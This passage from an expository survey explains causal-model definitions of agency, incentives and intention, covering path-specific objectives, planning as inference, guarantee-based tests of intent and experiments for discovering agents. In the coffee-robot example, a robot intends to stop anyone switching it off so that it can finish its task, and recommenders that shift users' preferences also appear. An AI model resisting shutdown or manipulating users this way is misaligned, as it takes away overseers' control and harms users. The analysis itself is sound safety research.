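For the path-specific agent, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person will stay on the path. Barging then achieves nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way and collects the reward of 10. It responds to where the person is, but doesn't move the person to get the ice cream.

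An agent can still influence a variable after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a simulated recommender in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if the delicate variables can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

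These path-specific effects are also hard to measure, because experiments alone cannot identify them beyond a single time step. For example, a user's loyalty to the platform could affect future clicks both directly and by changing the user's preferences. To count only the direct route, the calculation may need loyalty to have two different values at once, one for each route, which no experiment can produce. Designers can instead calculate the effect in a simulator, where they know all the equations, or make further assumptions about how the variables are related.

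### Planning as inference

An observation carries information backward along the arrows as well as forward, whereas an intervention carries it only forward. Seeing a grill's flame, for example, suggests that someone pressed the igniter. Planning as inference uses this backward step to choose actions, by treating success as already observed and inferring which actions probably led to it.

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables and calculated their probabilities given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. *An inference perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* traces the use of a yes-or-no variable for success to Cooper in 1988. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, proposed that human brains might plan in this way. The same account would then cover both planning and vision, which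 many researchers already described as inferring causes from effects. Botvinick and Toussaint noted that most of the work so far was theoretical, and that researchers still had to find predictions that would distinguish this account from its rivals.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a version that is now common in machine learning. At each time step, the state of the world and the agent's action both have arrows into a variable O, which is 1 if the step is "optimal" and 0 otherwise. Its probability depends on the reward r:

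P(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(r)

Rewards must be zero or negative here, so that the probability never exceeds 1. A reward of 0 makes O = 1 certain, and a reward of −2 gives it a probability of about 0.14. The planner then sets O to 1 at every step and calculates backward:

1. At the last step, find the probability of success for each action in each state.
2. At the step before, find the probability of success at that step and afterwards, allowing for the states that each action might lead to.
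3. Continue back to the present.
4. Give each action a probability in proportion to its chance of success from then on.

If the outcome of every action is certain, the sequence of actions with the highest total reward also has the highest probability.

### What conditioning on pleasure does to lung damage

The smoking graph shows why this procedure doesn't identify what an action is for. Suppose someone is equally likely to smoke or not before we take any goal into account. Smoking brings pleasure with probability 0.9 and lung damage with probability 0.6. Without smoking, each has probability 0.1. The overall probabilities are then 0.5 for pleasure and 0.35 for lung damage.

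If we treat pleasure as observed, the probability of smoking becomes 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9 by Bayes' rule. The probability of damage is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The last column shows the results of treating damage as observed instead.

| | No goal | Given pleasure | Given lung damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Pleasure | 0.50 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Lung damage | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1 |

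Conditioning on pleasure makes both the means (smoking) and the side effect (stained fingers) more likely. The size of the increase does not distinguish them either. If smoking always stains the fingers and nothing else does, both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

Holding the action fixed helps somewhat to identify the means. Among smokers, lung damage has a probability of 0.6 whether or not they feel pleasure. But if smoking causes pleasure by raising the level of nicotine in the blood, smokers who feel pleasure are more likely than other smokers to have high nicotine. This separates nicotine, which is on the path to pleasure, from lung damage, which is not. However, nicotine may also raise the heart rate. A fast heartbeat would then be more common among smokers who feel pleasure, even if nobody smokes to get a fast heartbeat. To rule it out as a means, we need the graph, which has no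 directed path from heart rate to pleasure.

### Conditioning on luck

When outcomes are random, pretending to have observed success also has the unwanted effect of raising the calculated probability of good luck. Success can come from good luck or from a good action, so the calculation raises the probability of both.

Suppose a traveller can take a slow road, with a reward of −2, or a mountain pass. The pass is equally likely to be open, with a reward of 0, or blocked, with a reward of −10. Its expected reward is −5, so the slow road is better on average. But under Levine's formula, the chance of success is exp(−2), or about 0.14, for the slow road and about 0.5 for the pass. If the traveller was equally likely to take either route, conditioning on success raises the probability of the pass to 0.79.

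A blocked pass would almost certainly mean failure. Given success, then, a traveller who took the pass almost certainly found it open, so the bad outcome hardly counts. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can control its actions and also partly control the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to those actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that exact inference in this model produces risk-seeking policies when the dynamics are random.

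The standard correction is to find the policy that comes closest to the distribution given success while holding the dynamics fixed, so the pass stays open with its true probability of 0.5. Levine shows that this is a form of variational inference, which approximates one probability distribution with another from a restricted set. Each action's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. The traveller's two options have weights exp(−2) and exp(−5), so the slow road gets a probability of 0.95.

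The corrected policy still takes the pass occasionally, because this kind of inference favours some randomness as well as reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes the randomness negligible, and the traveller then almost always takes the slow road. Without the correction, multiplying the rewards makes the traveller more likely to take the pass, because success on the slow road becomes less likely while the chance of success on the pass stays at one half.

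Toussaint and Storkey (2006) had dealt with the problem differently in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*. They objected that Attias's method required a fixed number of steps and did not maximise expected reward. In their model, the probability of success rises linearly with reward, and the planner chooses the policy most likely to succeed. If rewards are scaled so that a blocked pass scores 0, an open pass 1 and the slow road 0.8, the chance of success is 0.8 on the slow road and 0.5 over the pass, so the planner chooses the slow road. They prove that this method maximises expected reward for action sequences of any length, with later rewards counting for less.

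### Where the goal comes from

Active inference, a framework in the brain sciences developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also describes action as a kind of inference. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) describe it as the proposal that biological agents act to minimise "a variational bound on model evidence". Roughly, agents act so that their observations fit the predictions of their internal model.

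A model can represent a goal as an expectation. For instance, a thirsty animal's model assigns a high probability to being hydrated, and the animal drinks to make this come true. Similarly, the model of someone who smokes for pleasure would predict pleasure, and the model of someone who smokes to damage their lungs would predict lung damage. But a realistic smoker of either kind expects both, so to distinguish their goals, the modeller has to specify which expectations guide action and which only forecast its results.

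The modeller must make the same decision in an influence diagram, by choosing where the arrow into the utility node starts. In planning as inference, the modeller chooses which variable to treat as observed success, or writes the reward function that determines the probability of success. Both approaches start with a goal and calculate what the agent should do.

The economics survey points out that researchers can also query the same graphical model to infer rewards from observed behaviour. But the smoking puzzle applies here too, because watching someone smoke does not show where the arrow into the utility node starts unless the cigarettes change.

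Engineers who build a recommender are in a better position, because they wrote its objective and can put the utility node at clicks. But Everitt and colleagues define incentives by what every optimal policy would do, and an algorithm trained to maximise clicks may fall short of an optimal policy or may have learned to pursue something else that happened to coincide with clicks during training.

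## How can an intended means be told from a side effect?

Instrumental control incentives also cover effects that an agent merely puts up with. Since 2015, researchers have used causal models to define intention more narrowly. They ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act the same way if an outcome were going to happen regardless, and count the outcome as intended if the agent would not. The ordinary smoker intends the pleasure but not the lung damage, because the smoker would have no reason to buy cigarettes if the pleasure came anyway but would still buy them if the damage did.

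### Removing an outcome from the diagram

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) apply this idea to trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone throws a switch. They draw each dilemma as an influence diagram, find the optimal policy, then remove nodes and solve the diagram again. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a minimal set of nodes whose removal would change the optimal policy. Throwing a switch slightly lowers the agent's utility, so the agent throws it only if there is something to gain.

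They apply the definition to three layouts:

- **Side track.** The switch diverts the trolley from five people to one. Without the five, the agent would not throw the switch. Without the one, the agent still would. The agent therefore intends to save the five, and the one death is a side effect.
- **Loop track.** The side track rejoins the main track before the five people, so the trolley spares them only because hitting the one person stops it. Removing the hit would change the policy, but removing the death would not. The agent intends to hit the person but not to kill them.
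- **Side-side track.** The switch diverts the trolley from one person towards five, but a second switch can then send it down an empty track. An agent who throws the first switch intends to throw the second as well, and to save everyone.

Earlier research found that people consider it less permissible to throw the switch in the loop-track case than in the side-track case, although the same number of people live and die in both. The definition may explain this, because hitting someone is a means only in the loop-track case.

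An observer who sees someone throw a switch usually has to guess what that person wants. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model an observer who starts with probabilities for various desires, assuming that most agents want to save lives, a few want to kill, and some value a brother far above a stranger. The observer works out what an agent with each set of desires would do, discards the sets that do not fit the action, and infers the intention from those that remain.

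To test this model, they recruited 100 people online to read about a man named Hank who throws the switch. The 11 versions of the story all used the side track, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each branch. Participants said whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order to save those on the main track. In every version, they were more likely to infer an intention to save than one to kill. They inferred an intention to kill most often when the switch saved no more people than it killed, and when it killed the brother. The model fitted the average answers closely (R = 0.97), and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five did almost as well (R = 0.95).

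This is good evidence about how people infer desires, but weaker evidence about how they identify means. On a side track, killing the one person does nothing to save the others, so a participant who thought Hank acted in order to kill was treating the death as his end. The loop track does contrast a means with a side effect, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues only checked that the model agreed with the direction of earlier findings in that case.

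### Fixing an outcome in a causal model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, moved the definition to structural causal models. Their agent assigns a utility to each way the world might turn out, and may be unsure which causal model is correct. They fix a set of outcome variables at the values the agent's action would have given them, rather than removing them, and ask whether some alternative action would then be at least as good. If so, and if no smaller set is enough, the agent intends to affect every variable in the set.

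The definition of intention uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons to act. For example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis and there is little risk of jail. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and he would do the same to kill Rufus if Sibella were going to die anyway. He loses his reason to act only if both deaths are fixed, meaning that they would happen whatever he did, so he intends both. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death is enough to remove his reason, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

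Whether an effect counts as intended can depend on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, can pay for five schools and four clinics, or for two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and running either programme costs 1, so the first programme is worth 8 and the second 6. If the only alternative to the first programme is to do nothing, Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics, because doing nothing would be as good only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed. But if the second programme is also an alternative, guaranteeing the five schools raises its value to 9. This is more than the first programme's 8 even without guaranteeing the four clinics, so Daniel does not intend to support clinics.

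Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by letting the modeller choose a reference set of alternatives, which often contains only the default action. They accept that people may disagree about which set to use. Some of this flexibility fits how people talk about reasons. Someone who takes a job that will impress a girlfriend may intend to earn money when the alternative is unemployment, but not when it is another job with the same pay.

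An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, under which the agent intends to bring about the value with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible.

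### The garage fire

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work but defines intention for particular outcomes from the start. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In the main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 10, the garage is worth 4 to Bob, and losing Alice's car is worth −1 to him. Burning the garage is worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The table shows what happens when we guarantee some of the effects.

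| Guaranteed whatever Bob does | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Insurance money | 5 | 10 |
| Destruction of the car | 5 | −1 |
| Both | 5 | 9 |

If Bob were guaranteed the money, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still do better to burn the garage, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

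Bob has an instrumental control incentive on the car, because the fire would be worth 6 instead of 5 if it spared the car. The guarantee test is narrower, since it counts only effects that help explain the choice. Guaranteeing an unwelcome effect makes the alternative worse, so it cannot remove Bob's reason for choosing the fire.

In general, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative from the reference set, and Y a set of variables that includes the outcome in question. The main condition is:

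E(U | π) ≤ E(U with Y set to its values under π | π′)

The left-hand side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when the variables in Y are guaranteed to turn out as they would have under π. If Y contains only the insurance money, the condition is 5 ≤ 10, which is true.

The set Y must also be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if we take anything out of it. In the last row of the table, guaranteeing both the money and the destruction of the car makes leaving the garage alone worth 9, which also satisfies the inequality. Without the minimality requirement, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car. The requirement excludes the car from the set because guaranteeing the money is enough by itself.

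The minimal set may still need several members. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, although no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 and the donation costs 3, so giving is worth 3 overall. If one benefit is guaranteed whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth 2, and she still gives. If any two are guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 4, and she keeps it. Each benefit belongs to a minimal pair, so Alice intends all three. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter, which belongs to no minimal set because guaranteeing it adds nothing to the value of keeping the money.

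An agent can want an effect without intending it. Suppose the loss of Alice's car is worth 3 to Bob, which makes the fire worth 9. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, and he would have no reason to light the fire. He therefore wants the loss of the car but does not intend it. If the loss of the car is worth 6 to him, the fire is worth 12. Leaving the garage alone would be worth only 10 if the money were guaranteed, and 6 if the loss of the car were guaranteed. He would still light the fire unless both were guaranteed, so he intends both. Bob intends to destroy the car if he would burn the garage for that alone, which he would do if the loss of the car were worth more to him than the garage.

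### The bombers again

Unlike the path criterion, the guarantee test can tell the two bombers apart when civilian deaths weaken the enemy's resolve in both cases. Suppose that for the tactical bomber, destroying the military target is worth 10, weakening the enemy's resolve is worth 2 and flying the raid is worth −3, for a total of 9. If the civilians were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth only 2, so the tactical bomber would still fly and does not intend the deaths. The terror bomber's raid destroys nothing of military value. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly, and so intends the deaths.

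A harder case is a pilot who values the destruction of the target and the weakened resolve at 10 each. The raid is worth 17, and staying at home is just as good only if both the destruction of the target and the deaths are guaranteed. According to the test, this pilot intends the deaths. The pilot might reply that they flew only to destroy the target, although they knew that the deaths would help too. Defenders of double effect often want to allow for such a pilot, but the definition rules this out. It derives an agent's intentions from the agent's beliefs, utilities and available alternatives, so two pilots who share all three must have the same intentions.

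### Fetching coffee

Ward and colleagues use a coffee-making robot to show how the test treats a chain of means. The robot has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1, so the whole plan is worth 7. If the robot skipped getting the beans, it would make no coffee and the plan would be worth −2. If the beans were guaranteed, skipping that step would still produce coffee and the plan would be worth 8, which is more than 7, so the robot intends to get the beans. By the same calculation, it intends to operate the machine and to stay switched on. It does not intend the machine's noise, because guaranteeing the noise would not let it skip any step.

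Under this property, called means-end consistency, an agent who intends a result also intends the intermediate results necessary for it. Hal Ashton, a researcher on law and algorithms, proposed it as one of seven requirements for a definition of intent. The example also shows why AI safety researchers are interested in means. The robot intends to stay switched on because it cannot fetch coffee otherwise, even though nobody gave it that goal.

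### The viewer who falls asleep

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may intend an outcome on some occasions and not on others. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends submarines towards minefields. When the mines are to the east, the spy intends the submarines to go east. If the signal is lost and a submarine happens to go east anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause it to go there.

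The guarantee therefore applies only in certain settings, where a setting is one way the background variables might turn out. The collection of settings must also be minimal, so it excludes any setting where the guarantee is unnecessary.

A recommender algorithm shows how this differs from the 2018 definition. The algorithm's utility is the time a user spends watching. Suppose the user stays awake nine times in ten, and then watches for one hour if the programme is suitable and not at all otherwise. One time in ten the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as five hours of watching whatever the algorithm recommended. The average watch time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 hours for a suitable programme and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours for an unsuitable one.

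Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends to affect the viewing time and to bring about the best possible value, which is five hours. It would then intend the result that it has no influence over, but not the hour of viewing that explains its choice.

Ward and colleagues' definition reverses this. If one hour of viewing is guaranteed whenever the user is awake, an unsuitable programme also brings 1.4 hours, so the algorithm intends that hour. Guaranteeing the five hours when the user is asleep adds nothing, because they would happen anyway. The minimality condition therefore excludes those settings, and the algorithm does not intend the five hours.

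Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognised that their definition works best when actions have nearly certain results. They observe that people who buy lottery tickets hope to win the jackpot, but that it would be strange to say they intend to. Ward and colleagues' definition departs from ordinary speech here, because it implies that a winner who bought a ticket for the sake of the jackpot intentionally caused the win. Ashton's requirements give a legal reason to accept this. If people could intend only likely outcomes, they could attempt crimes that were unlikely to succeed and deny any intent.

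Settings also help to describe purposes that an agent fails to achieve. A robotic surgeon may operate on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient may die anyway. The surgeon did not intend the death. Its purpose was for the patient to survive, which it would have intentionally caused in the settings where the operation succeeds.

### Intention, causation and behaviour

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An actual cause is something that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion. For instance, suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown one if she had not. The bottle would have broken either way, but under the standard definition Suzy's throw is still the actual cause, because the bottle would not have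 broken if she had not thrown and Billy had still not thrown.

The proof establishes the stronger claim that, in the setting in question, the outcome would have been different under the alternative policy. So if Suzy knows that Billy is ready to throw, she does not intentionally break the bottle, even though she is the actual cause. The definition has a reasonable defence, although this result sounds wrong. If Suzy cares only about whether the bottle breaks, she gains nothing by throwing. If she wants to be the one who breaks it, the model needs a separate variable for whose rock hits the bottle, and she intends her rock to hit it.

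Ward and colleagues also prove that intention has the same path criterion as instrumental control incentives. A graph allows an agent to intend an outcome of X if and only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The two concepts still differ in the case where Bob regrets the loss of Alice's car.

In practice, nobody can read an artificial agent's beliefs and utilities directly. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the test, which replaces the inequality with a change in policy. If guaranteeing an outcome makes the agent behave differently, and the set of guaranteed outcomes is minimal, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this agrees with the original definition under two conditions:

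- The agent is robustly optimal, which means that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention.
- The agent chooses its present policy over the alternative only when the present one is strictly better.

The second condition deals with ties by ensuring that the robot stops fetching beans when they are guaranteed. If fetching had no downside for the robot, guaranteeing the beans would make fetching and not fetching equally good. Without the condition, the robot might go on fetching them, and we could not infer the intention from its behaviour.

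The behavioural version applies very widely. A thermostat turns the heater off if something else keeps the room warm, so it behaviourally intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover any system that adapts to interventions, but consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. They apply it to a game-playing agent and to the language model GPT-4. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses it to build benchmarks for language models.

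### Can one intend the explosion but not the deaths?

Suppose again that Louis wants to kill only Rufus, but knows that the explosion will certainly kill Sibella too. If the explosion were going to happen anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends the explosion. If only Sibella's death were guaranteed, he would still have the same reason to plant it, so he does not intend her death. Many people will find this too lenient. Critics of double effect have long raised this difficulty, which philosophers call the closeness problem.

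Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the loop track case to show how the result depends on the choice of variables. The agent intends only the hit if the hit and the death are separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. They suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

This is a demanding standard, since people can imagine surviving almost anything. Even the terror bomber could argue that the enemy's resolve depends only on the belief that civilians have died. But if the deaths and the belief are separate variables, guaranteeing either one would remove the reason for the raid, because the deaths produce the belief. The terror bomber therefore intends both, and the defence fails. The loop track case is different because the person's death itself does nothing to stop the trolley. The test can separate some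 harms that lie on the path to the end from others that merely accompany it, but it gives no rule for when two descriptions refer to the same event.

For some purposes, it may not matter whether the agent intended the death itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute the lower permissibility of the loop track to an intention to harm, and hitting someone with a trolley is a harm whether or not it kills them. Lawyers can also avoid the problem by recognising oblique, or indirect, intent. Direct intent requires that the agent wanted the outcome, but oblique intent covers side effects that the agent knew were almost certain. A person who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers.

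Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) starts from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and covers the wider legal category. Halpern and Meir Friedenberg later presented *Intents in Actions* (2025) at a conference on artificial intelligence and law.

### Outcomes that come as a package

The guarantee test can also go wrong when an agent cares about a means for its own sake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. The grades and the job each have a utility of 10, and the effort of studying lowers utility by 1, so studying yields 19. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would yield only 10. If the grades were guaranteed, not studying would yield 20, because the job follows from the grades. The grades alone are therefore a minimal set, and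 the test implies that the student does not intend to get the job.

That answer is plainly wrong, since the student values the job as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job removes the reason to study, while guaranteeing either one alone does not, so the student intends both. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality requirement, so their definition needs the same correction. A modeller can make this correction only after noticing that the first answer was wrong.

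Some outcomes cannot be fixed separately. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, study these with logic instead of causal graphs. They start from the familiar problem that, in standard logics, someone who intends one thing also intends everything that follows from it. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and knows that this will hurt, would then also intend to be in pain.

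Khaitovich and Özgün argue that the problem remains even when two claims are equivalent and the agent knows it. Suppose a dentist tells a patient that he will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. If the patient agrees to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows the two are equivalent. A logic that can treat equivalent claims differently is called hyperintensional.

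In another of their examples, a citizen pays taxes to stay out of trouble, in a country where the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. The citizen intends to pay, but not to fund the ceremonies. A causal graph can handle this case because paying leads both to the ceremonies and to staying out of trouble, and a citizen who refused to pay would still get into trouble even if the ceremonies were guaranteed. It cannot handle the dental patient in the same way, because no intervention could change the chance of saving the teeth without also changing the chance of losing them.

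Their solution is to relate intentions to a decision problem, which is the practical question that the agent is trying to settle. An agent intends a claim if two conditions hold:

1. The claim is true in every possible world where the agent's intention succeeds.
2. Making the claim true is at least a partial solution to the agent's decision problem.

The tooth pain meets the first condition but not the second. The logic still allows some inferences. If an agent intends one thing, and a second thing both necessarily follows from it and helps to solve the decision problem, then the agent intends the second thing too. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms are sound and complete, so they yield all and only the inferences that are valid in these models.

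One approach treats decision problems as basic objects with no internal structure, because earlier theories defined a problem by its possible solutions and so could not distinguish two problems with the same solutions. For example, suppose a clerk is looking for the ticket for train (2;13), which leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk knows when and where the train leaves, but is only matching the number the customer gave. Finding the ticket with that number and finding the ticket for platform 2 at 13:00 have the same solution, but only the first is what the clerk is trying to do.

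The logic can therefore represent distinctions that the guarantee test misses, but the modeller has to specify which claims help to solve which problems. For a bomber, the modeller would have to decide in advance whether the deaths are part of the solution, which is what we wanted to find out.

### Whose model?

An agent's intentions depend on what the agent believes. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not kill him intentionally. Ward and colleagues explain this with two graphs. The true graph has one variable for the death of the pedestrian, who is the uncle. In the graph of the driver's beliefs, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so running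 over the pedestrian does not cause the uncle's death.

Using the agent's own graph also accounts for a person who performs magical rites for health. If they came to believe their health was guaranteed, they would have no reason to continue. This would be evidence that health was their purpose, even though the rites do nothing.

An observer who infers intent from behaviour has to know what the agent believes about the situation. Bob will still light the fire if the insurance company has secretly decided to pay him anyway, because he doesn't know about the decision. Telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed can also change more than its belief about that outcome, for example by making the agent suspicious.

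How to tell means from side effects is less clear for a system that may have no beliefs about the effects of its actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without building a model that predicts what each action will do. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intent, which requires that someone wants an outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward could stand in for wanting, and training does make successful actions more likely. But the paper concedes that applying the word "belief" to an agent with no model may be a stretch.

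One alternative is to look for the intention in the system's design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' test as part of a definition of deception, but counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This is easier to check when the designers have documented their choices. However, it identifies what the designers intended, and a trained system may not act for the reasons they had in mind.

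Another way to apply the test to an agent without a model is to retrain it. Suppose the agent has learned to fetch beans, and someone then fills the machine with them. The agent may keep fetching beans out of habit, which would suggest that it never intended to get them. But if it trains again with the machine always full and a penalty for fetching, it should learn to stop, so guaranteeing the beans does change what it learns.

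## Can experiments show which variables a system acts for?

Retraining the coffee robot with the machine always full changes the conditions under which it learns its policy, whereas filling the machine on a single morning changes only what happens that day. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes of the first kind, which a system can learn about, to work out which of its variables are decisions and which are the ends those decisions serve. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

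### Changes that an agent can adapt to

An ordinary smoker's behaviour depends on the fact that smoking causes pleasure, but a graph of smoking, pleasure and lung damage has no node for this fact. A mechanism variable is an extra node that fills this gap by representing how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. Diagrams mark it with a tilde, so X̃ is the mechanism of X. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow from the mechanism of pleasure to the mechanism of smoking means that the smoker's policy depends on whether cigarettes give pleasure.

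Most work on causality assumes that mechanisms do not influence each other. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for agents, because an agent's policy depends on the mechanisms that determine its results.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If someone intervenes on the mechanism of the grass by replacing it with a type that needs less water, Mr Jones may water it less. If someone secretly paints the grass green, the intervention affects only its colour on that occasion, and Mr Jones's watering policy stays the same. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call an intervention pre-policy if agents can take it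 into account when choosing their policies, and post-policy if they cannot. A secret change to cigarettes is post-policy, so the smoker lights up as before. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* assumes that either every agent knows about an intervention in advance or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents know about.

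### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not.

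The causal graph is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X is its position and U is whether it gets the cheese. The mouse can find the cheese by moving as intended to the correct side or by slipping there, so the expected utilities are:

- Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The best policy is to go right. The table shows what happens if experimenters move the cheese or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

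| Probability of moving as intended | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Utility of going right | Utility of going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The mouse has to find out about these changes before it can adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same situation many times. An intervention on a mechanism lasts for all the trials, so the mouse can learn from it, whereas an intervention on an ordinary variable happens in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning.

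The mouse's policy responds to the location of the cheese and to the slipperiness of the ice. The graph therefore needs two arrows between mechanisms, Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃. So far, the graph doesn't show that the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a means of getting it.

### Cutting a means off from its end

Experimenters can test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by giving it cheese wherever it ends up. Going left and going right are then both worth 1, so changing the ice no longer gives the mouse a reason to change its policy, even though it still changes where the mouse ends up. The mouse was adapting to the ice only because its position affected whether it got the cheese.

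The cheese has no effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut it off from, and the mouse still responds to its location. But the mouse would stop responding to the cheese's location if the mouse's choice had no effects. For example, if experimenters always carried the mouse to the right-hand square, it would have no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

Kenton and colleagues use these two tests to define a terminal edge, which marks that a decision adapts to a variable for that variable's own sake. An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if:

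1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ under at least one intervention that stops W from affecting its children, the variables at the end of its outgoing arrows.
2. Ṽ never responds to W̃ under interventions that stop V from affecting its own children.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes both tests, but the arrow from the position's mechanism fails the first. The second test excludes mechanisms that change for reasons unrelated to their effects. For instance, a program that learns to predict clicks from users' data will change if users' habits change, even if nobody uses its predictions.

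These tests also distinguish the two smokers. The ordinary smoker has a terminal edge from the mechanism of pleasure, and the perverse smoker has one from the mechanism of lung damage. But a smoker who wants to avoid lung damage also has a terminal edge from the mechanism of lung damage. Suppose pleasure is worth 5 to this smoker, lung damage is worth −1 and cigarettes cost 1. If a brand gives pleasure three times in ten, smoking it is worth 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 if it is harmless and −0.5 if it causes lung damage. The smoker's policy therefore depends on whether the brand causes lung damage.

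This is reasonable, since the smoker does care about lung damage for its own sake. But it means that a terminal edge can lead from an unwelcome side effect as well as from an end. To tell them apart, we need to know how the agent responds. When a brand becomes harmful, this smoker quits and the perverse smoker starts.

### Does the future influence the past?

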